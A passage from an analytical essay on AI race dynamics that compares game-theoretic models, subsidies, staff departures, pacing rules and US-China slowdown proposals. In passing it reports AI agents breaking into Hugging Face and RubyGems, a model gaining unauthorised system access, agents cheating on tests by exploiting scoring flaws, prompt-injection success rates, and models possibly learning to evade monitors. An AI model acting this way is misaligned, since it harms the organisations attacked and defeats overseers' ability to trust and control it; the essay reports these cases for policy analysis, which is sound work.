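When *g* is larger than *f*, more concern makes things worse. A developer that trusts itself more than its rivals thinks that holding back would increase the danger, so the more it fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to win. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". The commenter quoted earlier gave AI an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and 60% if another company does. With those estimates, launching in the example is better than waiting by 7 units instead of 3. If the harm from a catastrophe doubles to 40, the advantage grows to 11.

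Concern can also lower risk if one project's restraint leads the other to hold back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, assumes there is no danger if neither side builds. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of one is enough for each side to prefer pausing, provided it expects the other to pause. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. When the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, as in Gan's model, pausing can be better whatever the rival does.

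Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risk exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins. Tan assumes that once a race is under way, the rival will speed up regardless of what the other side does.

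*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a state may gain by pausing even while its rival races. In the paper's model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses has none. For two evenly matched states competing for a winner-take-all prize, with little uncertainty about the technology, the model's formulas imply that a state should pause alongside its rival if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It should pause alone if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad.

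The second result depends on an odd feature of the model, which gives a state that pauses against a racing rival an 18% chance of winning. Because that state would win safely, pausing lowers the total risk from 15% to about 12%. If pausing meant certain defeat, the risk would be 15% either way, and the possibility of catastrophe would again not affect the state's decision.

Tan's argument therefore fits best at the end of a race, when two projects are ready to launch and neither can stop the other. Gan's argument fits the months before that, when each company is still deciding how fast to work and its current models can already do damage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also covers this earlier period. In that paper, the company behind always races, while the leader goes a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

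Tan expects that even a serious accident short of extinction would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In 2026 OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which is some evidence that an accident can slow a company down. But the pause was temporary, and OpenAI had no finished superintelligence to launch.

A campaign that tells developers only how terrible a catastrophe would be may push a self-confident developer to go faster. It can instead present evidence that the developer's own systems are unsafe, which narrows the gap between *g* and *f*, or that rivals would also hold back, which lowers *g*.

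Tan's own remedies change the rewards instead. One is to make a company pay a deposit before it launches, which it would forfeit by launching without an independent safety certificate. Only the company that launches would lose its deposit, so this cost doesn't cancel out. To prevent every launch that would leave the two sides worse off in total, the deposit would have to be twice one side's loss from the catastrophe, which no company could afford. A smaller deposit would still prevent some of these launches.

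The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, giving the runner-up about 44% of it would prevent every such launch. Gan's and Tan's calculations both support making victory less valuable, but they lead to different conclusions about whether fear of a catastrophe can slow a race by itself.

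## Does it help to favour the more careful project?

Campaigns for AI safety may mostly slow the developers who are willing to listen. If those developers hold back while others carry on, people who care less about safety take the lead. Grace attributes this argument to the blogger Scott Alexander, who also applies it to countries. Campaigners in America would mainly slow American projects, and the outcome would depend on the competence and values of whoever came first in another country. On this view, someone worried about AI should help the careful projects and hinder the rest.

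Alexander also worries that a campaign against AI companies could damage goodwill. Many safety researchers are friends with people who build AI, and the researchers could lose their influence at the companies.

### How much is a careful winner worth?

In one version of the argument, the choice is between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook building it in 2044. The dates are invented, but they illustrate that a later win by a careless developer would at least give safety researchers more time.

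Suppose the careful company's AI would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.2, and the careless company's AI, if built in the same year, would cause one with probability 0.4. If the careful company stops, the careless one succeeds four years later than the careful one would have. The two outcomes are equally risky if research halves the danger over those four years, a reduction of about 16% a year.

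Real gaps between projects are much shorter. If the danger halves every eight months, as it does at full speed in Gan's model, a careless rival seven months behind would arrive with a risk of about 22%, nearly as low as the careful company's 20%. A rival three months behind would arrive with a risk of 31%. The careful company therefore adds little risk by stepping aside when the next project is far behind, but a lot when it is close, provided that the rival uses what others have learned.

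If the leading project stops, its followers also have nothing new to copy. If distillation accounts for about half a year of Chinese developers' progress, that progress would slow once American models stopped improving.

Most campaigns ask for much less than stopping. Grace thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, so a regulation seems worthless to them unless it blocks every dangerous project. A careful company with a three-month lead that loses one month is still ahead, but it has less time to spend on precautions.

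A campaign is unlikely to persuade a company that spends a small share of its money on safety to give up its most profitable work. The company may agree more readily to fund research that could reveal problems, or to let outsiders test its models, and neither reduces its lead by much. Strong evidence of danger has an advantage over moral pressure because it can persuade sceptical companies as well as worried ones. Badly written rules can have the bias that Alexander fears. For example, a limit on companies that say they are building human-level AI would miss a competitor that builds the same thing and calls it a tool.

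### Changing one developer's price

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* asks what happens when a funder makes computing power cheaper for one developer. Each developer in the paper's model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Let *X* be the amount spent on performance and *Y* the amount spent on safety. Then

performance *P* = *B* × *X*^β

safety *S* = *A* × *Y*^α ÷ *P*^θ

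*A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of research are, and α and β measure how much each gains from more computing power. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 2, doubling performance cuts safety to a quarter unless the developer spends more on safety.

*S* is the odds that the developer's AI causes no disaster, so *S* = 9 means a 90% chance that it doesn't. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case each developer loses *d*. Every developer also pays for its computing power.

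Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager could not solve their model with algebra, so they had a computer adjust each developer's choices in turn until neither wanted to change. Their findings are patterns they observed across many settings and have not proved mathematically.

Export controls would enter the model by making a rival's chips more expensive. Like a subsidy to the other developer, this changes the two developers' relative costs. But the paper's results on treating developers differently all concern subsidies, and they may not apply to export controls, because a subsidy lowers the average price of computing power while a restriction raises it.

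### A small subsidy and a very large one

A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants. The other developer can no longer compete, so the subsidised one can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing power on safety. A modest subsidy can instead raise the risk.

An example shows how large the subsidy may have to be. Take two identical developers with α = β = 0.5, θ = 2, *A* = *B* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, and suppose that either one's AI can cause a disaster. With a full price of 1, the model's equations give:

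| Price one developer pays | Its chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 18.7% |
| Half | 55% | 19.1% |
| One fifth | 60% | 19.0% |
| 3% | 70% | 17.6% |
| 0.2% | 80% | 14% |

Here even an 80% discount on computing leaves the risk slightly higher than no discount. Few funders could cover 97% of a leading company's computing costs, so the reassuring result matters mainly to governments. The result also depends on developers wanting performance only in order to win. A company that wanted more capable AI for its own sake would spend some of its discounted computing power on performance, and the result would no longer strictly hold.

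Subsidies can also go to the developer that is better at turning computing power into performance. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising this developer is safer than subsidising its competitor whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case where better performance makes safety harder. If any developer can cause a disaster, it is safer only when θ is high enough. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and subsidising the stronger one widens the gap between them, which pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety. When θ is very high, it is best to subsidise neither.

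### Two meanings of "careful"

A developer may be careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, which in the model means it believes *A* is low. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that subsidising such a developer reliably does more for safety than subsidising its competitor only if their beliefs differ greatly and the winner alone can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ less, subsidising the less careful developer is sometimes safer.

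A developer may also be careful because it thinks a disaster would be very costly, which means a high *d*. Here the intuition fails more often. In the next example, a disaster costs the careful developer 1 and the careless one 0.5, and everything else is as before:

| What changes | Careful developer's chance of winning | Danger from the careful developer | Danger from the careless one | Chance of disaster |
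|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 7.2% | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| Careful developer pays half | 51% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| Careless developer pays half | 42% | 7.2% | 9.5% | 16.1% |
| Careless developer pays double | 51% | 7.0% | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| Careful developer pays double | 42% | 6.8% | 9.0% | 15.3% |

Helping the careful developer makes the careless one take fewer precautions to keep up, and the careful developer's own efforts don't make up for this. Helping the careless developer does less harm, because it is under somewhat less pressure when it is further ahead, and its careful competitor won't give up much safety to catch up. This resembles the earlier race model, in which a worried follower let the leader take more precautions.

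Both price increases reduce the risk, because safety gets harder so quickly in this example that developers are safer when they can afford less of everything. When the developers are identical, raising the price for both lowers the risk if θ is greater than α/β (α/β = 1 here).

The differences in the table are small, and other assumptions reverse them. If safety research is ten times as productive and performance research half as productive as in one of the paper's examples, a subsidy to the careful developer becomes the better choice when θ is high. The paper gives no simple rule for telling which case applies. Its model also leaves out a developer that cares only about safety, not the prize, and could spend a whole subsidy on making AI safer.

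Real companies may be careful in both senses. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said that Anthropic's staff understand what is at stake while many at OpenAI have not fully taken it in, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). This suggests a higher *d* at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, replied that the company was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to have one, so he evidently doesn't think safety is easy. But the favourable result requires competitors who think safety is *much* easier, and nobody has measured how far the companies' beliefs differ.

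### Everyone is the careful one

Coxon also said that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build superintelligence themselves despite the risk. Other developers can reason the same way. Some point to a nonprofit board or a large safety team. Others think the greater danger is a Chinese dictatorship with superintelligence, which lets any American company see itself as the safer choice. If three companies each believe they are twice as safe as the other two, at least two of them are wrong.

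OpenAI promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI would have a say in whether a competitor was careful enough to deserve its help.

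An outsider needs better evidence than a company's opinion of itself, because slowing the safer project raises the risk. If slowing the riskier project lowers the risk by 0.020, as in the earlier example, slowing the safer one by as much raises it by 0.020. If the outsider picks correctly with probability *t*, the expected reduction in risk is 0.020 × (2*t* − 1). That is 0.010 if the outsider is right three quarters of the time, 0.004 at 60%, and zero at 50%.

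### Testing the models

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 tests of AI models. Some of the tests measure how often an AI agent cheats, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing its task.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

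Google does much better on another test, which measures whether an agent obeys instructions that attackers have hidden in a web page or document it reads. Given up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result of any model, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An outsider relying on a single test could therefore rank Google near the bottom, using cheating, or first, using hidden instructions. The two tests also used different Google models, so a score for one model is a poor guide to its developer.

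The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench also measures cheating but ranks the models differently. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is the most honest, with an 11% chance of cheating, and Muse Spark 1.3 is second with 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Any OpenAI model on that list must therefore have scored 39% or worse, though OpenAI comes first in Gray Swan's test. The two tests may have covered different versions and used different tasks. In both, Grok cheats a lot and recent Claude models cheat relatively little, and that agreement is more informative than the exact order at the top.

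Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It also runs private evaluations for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, which makes some of the models tested. Nvidia's poor result on hidden instructions at least suggests that the partnership didn't get it a good score.

The larger problem is that these tests measure how a model behaves, not how careful its developer is. A developer can reduce cheating because customers dislike it, while racing to build a more dangerous successor. Public tests also can't cover models that companies keep private. And a low cheating score may mean the model hides its cheating well. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade the systems that monitor them.

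### Incidents and inspections

Accidents are harder to dismiss than test scores, but they depend heavily on luck. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face partly through luck.

A simple calculation supports this caution. Suppose one company averages one serious incident a year and a more careless one averages two, with incidents occurring independently. The careful company would have fewer incidents in only about 61% of years, more in about 18%, and the same number in the rest. By the earlier formula, an outsider who was right 61% of the time would get less than a quarter of the benefit of certainty.

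The public also learns of incidents late. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system in January (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*). Two days later, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked the software repository RubyGems in May. Anthropic then expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts. A company that searches that thoroughly will probably find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so a long list of disclosures can be a sign of care.

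Benton wants companies to report incidents and near-misses, disclose how close they are to building AI that improves itself, and meet minimum safety standards that outsiders check. If every company had to report by the same rules, their reports would be much easier to compare.

Outside evaluators can see things that public tests miss, such as unreleased models, a model's raw reasoning and the company's internal decisions. But they usually need the company's permission, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and they can't compare a company that lets them in with one that doesn't. A company's willingness to admit evaluators is a useful sign that it is careful, because a company with something to hide risks more by letting them in, though a company may also do so to improve its reputation.

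None of this evidence reliably ranks the three leading American companies. It does show large differences between some models, which is enough to choose which companies to press for better safeguards. Slowing a company requires more confidence, because slowing the wrong one raises the risk, while pressing the wrong one for better safeguards only wastes some of the money.

### Should safety-minded employees leave?

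Employees face the same choice when they decide where to work. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded staff to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind today's models, addressed the letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved.

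Bengio wants companies, governments and employees to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He doesn't want to help one company beat the others. When the interviewer mentioned that Anthropic's stock-market listing had made many employees rich, Bengio said that those who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing. He also co-leads LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to develop safe AI, so he is proposing another use for employees' skills as well as a boycott.

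Alexander's objection applies to this appeal. The people most likely to follow Bengio's advice work where safety concern is already common, so the more careful companies would lose the most staff. Grace lists the related argument that worried people inside AI companies can push them towards safer choices, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If everyone who raises such concerns leaves, the next risky rollout may go ahead.

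The effect of leaving depends on the job. A researcher who makes models more capable slows the company by leaving. Coxon had this kind of job at Anthropic, training new models on huge amounts of data. A safety researcher who leaves may hardly slow the company and may make its AI more dangerous. Suppose a company with a 40% chance of finishing first loses enough safety staff to raise its danger from 0.20 to 0.22. Total risk then rises by 0.008, which is more than the 0.006 reduction from delaying every Chinese project by a month in the middle case.

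Leaving can still be the better choice for safety researchers whose managers ignore them, or whose presence mainly helps the company look responsible. The choice also depends on what they would do next. At METR, Benton can examine several companies' models and speak more freely about their problems. Suppose three companies have a combined 85% chance of finishing first. An evaluator who lowered the danger at each by 0.005 would reduce total risk by about 0.004. A safety researcher at a single company with a 40% chance of finishing first would have to lower its danger by more than 0.01 to do as much.

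Resignations will also attract less attention as they become common, so the hundredth would do less than Coxon's to warn the public. Bengio's advice is therefore most convincing for people who make models more capable, especially at the less careful companies, though fewer people there are likely to take it.

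## Could an agreed slowdown replace both?

Companies and governments will agree to slow down only if they fear what might happen otherwise, so an agreement depends on safety concern. Once in force, the agreement slows every rival without cutting off anyone's chips or attacking anyone's data centre. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers risk more than any other change, but Gan assumes that the rule exists. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask whether two companies that care only about profit would restrain themselves without such a rule.

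### Two companies and a safety threshold

Each company in the model can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, and can change speed at any moment. A *safety threshold* represents how much capability the world can handle, given the state of safety research and institutions. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a company at top speed. There is no danger while the best AI stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival's capability grows.

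In an example with invented figures, working at top speed adds 40 percentage points a year to a company's own profit growth and takes 20 points from its rival's. Safety advances at half the top speed, and any AI above the threshold carries the same yearly risk. If both companies race, their profits grow by 20% a year until a disaster happens. If both *pace*, advancing exactly as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 10% a year without risk. When both pace, each gives up 10 points of growth, which is worthwhile if racing carries a risk above 10% a year.

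The company loses more if it slows down alone, because it gives up 20 points of its own growth while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It would slow down alone only if the risk were above 20% a year.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing |
| 10 to 20% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Pacing |

In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α. Here *g* is the speed of safe development as a share of top speed, α is what a company gains from its own progress, and β is what it loses from its rival's.

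Between the cutoffs, both companies would be better off if both paced, but each will pace only if it expects the other to. A public promise can help even if it isn't binding. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the AI employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

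### Why a leader might wait

A company that is slightly ahead may do best to let its rival catch up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and the risk lies between the two cutoffs. The leader slows to the pace of safety while the follower races, and once they are level, both move at that pace.

The leader loses its lead for good, but it also escapes the danger of a permanent race. Measured against its current profits, racing on is worth 0.345 to the leader. If it slows down and the rival also slows down after catching up, the model's equations give 0.370. If the rival races on instead, slowing down is worth 0.340. The possible gain is about five times the possible loss, so slowing down is worthwhile if the rival is at least 17% likely to join in.

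The threat of a renewed race can keep both companies to an agreed slowdown. Each company paces as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the risk is below the upper cutoff, this threat works if and only if both companies prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing.

But a leader already far above the threshold may never stop, because it would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, and its existing AI would remain dangerous throughout. Companies that postpone an agreement too long may therefore lose the chance to make one.

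### What persuasion and research can change

If company leaders act on the risk they perceive, raising safety concern can make an agreement possible. With the model's invented figures, leaders who put the yearly risk at 8% will race whatever anyone proposes. At 12%, they would slow down if they trusted each other to do the same. Above 20%, a leader would slow down even against a rival that always raced. The companies in the model count only their own lost profits, so leaders who also care about everyone else would accept an agreement at a lower risk.

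Faster safety research also favours pacing, because companies then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If safety advanced at 80% of top speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall from 10% and 20% to 4% and 8%. But in Gan's model, better safety research makes companies race faster. The difference is that companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can avoid all the danger by staying at the threshold, while those in Gan's model can only reduce it.

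Safety research makes an agreement easier to reach, but even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race if the danger grows gradually as AI moves beyond the threshold. Faster progress delays the point at which a race becomes dangerous, and companies care less about a danger that is years away. In the example with the waiting leader, racing stops being an equilibrium once each unit of capability above the threshold adds more than about 7.5 to the risk per unit of time. This figure falls towards 4, but never below it, as safety progress approaches its top speed. If each unit adds less than 4, the companies can still end up racing unless they reach an agreement.

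### Hidden models

Secrecy weakens any agreement, because a company can cheat before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between building an AI model and deploying it, during which nobody outside the company knows what it can do. A cheating company can race throughout the delay and have a lasting lead by the time its rival responds.

The longest delay that still allows pacing depends on the risk. With the invented figures and a discount rate of 30% a year, the model gives:

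| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3.1 years |
| 20% or more | Any length |

When the risk is barely high enough for an agreement, even a few months of secrecy can prevent it. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased AI systems shorten that period. The model assumes that a hidden system is harmless until deployment, but real systems have already broken out of tests, so it may understate the harm from secrecy.

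### What Amodei proposes

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing AI was impossible because autocracies would carry on. By September Amodei had changed his mind, he says, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

His September plan has three steps. First, each leading company admits outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports but not unfavourable findings. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, which would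 require the American government to exempt them from antitrust law. Third, democracies negotiate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

One of the more ambitious levels is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei compares with the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way a satellite can count missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. For the same reason, a first AI treaty would probably limit something visible, such as chips.

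The second essay, from November, turns the domestic part of the plan into principles for a law. As Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them, companies at or near the front would have to:

- assess the risks before they train, use internally or release a new model, and disclose serious incidents
- let the government or licensed testers examine their models, with the authorities able to block unacceptably risky ones
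- give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees
- wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, or longer if the responsible agency says so
- meet safety and security standards that match a model's abilities, or face a halt to its training or deployment

Anthropic's six-week delay was meant as a first voluntary step toward an agreed slowdown. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders responded by suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

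People use "pacing" to mean so many things that its supporters and opponents often argue about different policies. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how to enforce it.

### Rules for American companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives four more precise answers.

The simplest slowdown is a temporary pause, in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. The government could impose this almost immediately, but it would also stop safety research that needs computing power.

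A longer-lasting rule would reserve perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Companies might pass off capability research as safety work, and a regulator could hardly tell the difference. The project proposes making them publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, so a company that cheated would be paying for research its competitors could use for free. But researchers might avoid experiments on their best models for fear of giving away secrets, so the project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%.

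Alternatively, companies could agree to wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This would slow progress most when AI is improving fastest, and the public would usually see a model before companies used it to build the next one.

The project's preferred rule would limit the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and the government would cap it, perhaps at 1% a month. In the project's example, which also supplied Gan's starting figures, three companies racing for 18 months together run a 75% risk of AI takeover, or about 2.6% a month for each company. The project thinks the rule could lower the total to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

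A limit on risk rewards precautions that a limit on speed does not, such as using a less efficient but safer design. But a limit on risk depends on the judgment of assessors. Companies will lobby them, and a government could use them against a company it dislikes. The project admits that limits on computing power are harder to abuse. However, most of the extra time those limits provide comes early, when AI is less dangerous and less useful for safety research.

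### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's international proposal, Plan A, is a story about what would happen if America made only good decisions until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten how a deal with China could work without trust.

The two governments first take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture. They then find the existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which need too much electricity to hide easily. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. All these chips go to data centres that each side can inspect, using monitoring technology that would take one or two years to prepare.

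AI companies continue to train and sell models in these data centres, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the limit when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and they use that AI to work out how to make more capable AI safe.

The deal can't last forever. Governments might abandon it, as happened with the Iran nuclear agreement. A country that had hidden 1.5% of the chips could build dangerous AI on its own, though the project thinks this would take more than a decade. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a small laboratory might eventually be able to train AI that now requires a vast data centre. Plan A is therefore meant to finish within a decade or two.

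The project expects China to accept partly because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States may refuse because, like Fudenberg and Koh's leader, it would have to give up its lead for a safer future. To accept, it would need to believe that the danger is large and that China would keep to the deal.

### If only America slows down

ChinaTalk thinks China is unlikely to overtake a slower America in the short run, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. It estimates that without American advances to follow, they would be about twice as far behind as they are now. Congressman Greg Casar makes the same point in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

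The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The United States could speed up again if China came close. So a one-sided slowdown can provide about a year of extra time, while an international agreement could provide several years or even decades.

Limits on computing power or on automated research would shorten the American lead. ChinaTalk expects the loss to be smaller than people think, because each further step in capability takes many times more computing power. By the rule used earlier, reducing the American advantage from 16 times to eight would cut the lead from 6.5 months to about 3.3.

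Strict limits would reduce the American lead more. If a company that now uses half its computing power for capability research could use only a tenth, the American advantage would shrink from 16 times to about three. The lead from computing power alone would then fall from 13 months to about five and a half in the long run. A follower could close nearly all of that remaining gap by copying, but couldn't get ahead that way.

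If American companies held each new model back from release for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap between them would probably stay the same and might even widen. Developers could use the extra months to test the models, and everyone else could prepare for them.

A release delay doesn't slow research inside the company. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test. A delay also makes it harder for rivals to see what a company has built, which makes restraint less stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A government that wants both longer testing and an agreed slowdown should therefore let evaluators report on models before release.

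### Fear of losing to China

President Trump rejected the September appeal for a slowdown and called the danger a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also said restrictions would help China, and Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, doubts that China would follow if America held back, MeriTalk reports.

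The fear of falling behind is reasonable if a small lead could decide which country dominates the world. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". But how much ground America would lose depends on the rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change America's position by perhaps 1 or 2%, and notes that most people who want a pause want China to pause too. That estimate covers modest rules, and the AI Futures Project's limits on computing power would set America back much further.

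According to Alberto, the Global Times called the slowdown an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Amodei's position gives Chinese critics some grounds for this view, because he wants tighter chip controls, better security and action against distillation as well as a slower race. Anthropic has written that such measures could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether America is proposing a limit for both countries or a way to keep China permanently in second place.

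### A shield for incumbents?

Other critics think the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and use them to exclude newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut a company down. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually end up controlling their own regulation.

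Amodei published his second essay 11 days after Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, which gives readers a reason to be suspicious of the timing. An antitrust exemption would also let competitors discuss how fast to improve their products, which is normally illegal because it can harm customers.

However, some of what Amodei asks for would cost Anthropic money. According to thezvi, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they have obeyed the rules. A company looking mainly for protection would ask for the opposite. His rules also would not apply to small companies until they approached the frontier of AI development.

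Measures that raise companies' profits can also improve safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies slow down purely for profit, and in the example with the waiting leader, two level companies that pace themselves are worth 16% more than two that race. In Gan's model, keeping out a fourth competitor makes the race safer. The critics may be right that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies, but that alone would not make it a bad idea. The larger danger is a rule that shuts out newcomers while the incumbents keep racing, so any slowdown rule should bind the incumbents and let outsiders check their compliance.

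Casar has the opposite complaint, that slowing AI is not enough. On the evening the second essay appeared, he called on social media for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Does pressure help or hurt an agreement?

Slowing China could make it more willing to negotiate. Plan A relies on China wanting a tie, which it would no longer want if it were ahead. The United States could also offer to relax chip controls in return for inspections. Anthropic's essay *2028* adds that a large lead would help the United States engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

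American pressure on China has not ruled out every agreement. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that in November 2024, two years after the chip controls began, the two countries agreed not to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Amodei notes that around the time of a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But neither measure required a country to give up any capability, so they provide little evidence on whether China would accept a limit on its best models while America restricts its access to chips.

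A wider gap can also make the leader less willing to slow down. In the example where Fudenberg and Koh's leader waits for a tie, slowing the follower until the gap triples would make the wait so long that the leader would do better to keep racing than to slow down at once. Pressure on China may therefore make Beijing more interested in a deal and Washington less so.

The New Indian Express describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. This favours sharing evidence of danger with China. Amodei's first essay has one sentence on that subject and three paragraphs on chips.

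The way politicians justify pressure matters too. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate against a shared threat, though the study didn't test political leaders. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. China might negotiate, but it might also steal models or put everything into a secret programme.

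Even a small change in the chance of an agreement could outweigh the direct benefit of a delay. In the earlier example, total risk was about 22%, and delaying Chinese projects by a month lowered it by 0.6 percentage points. An agreement that halved total risk would lower it by about 11 points, so the delay would do net harm if it reduced the chance of agreement by more than about 5.5 points. If it raised that chance by 5.5 points, its benefit would roughly double. Nobody has measured how such a delay affects the chance of agreement, and the direction of the effect probably depends on what the United States offers.

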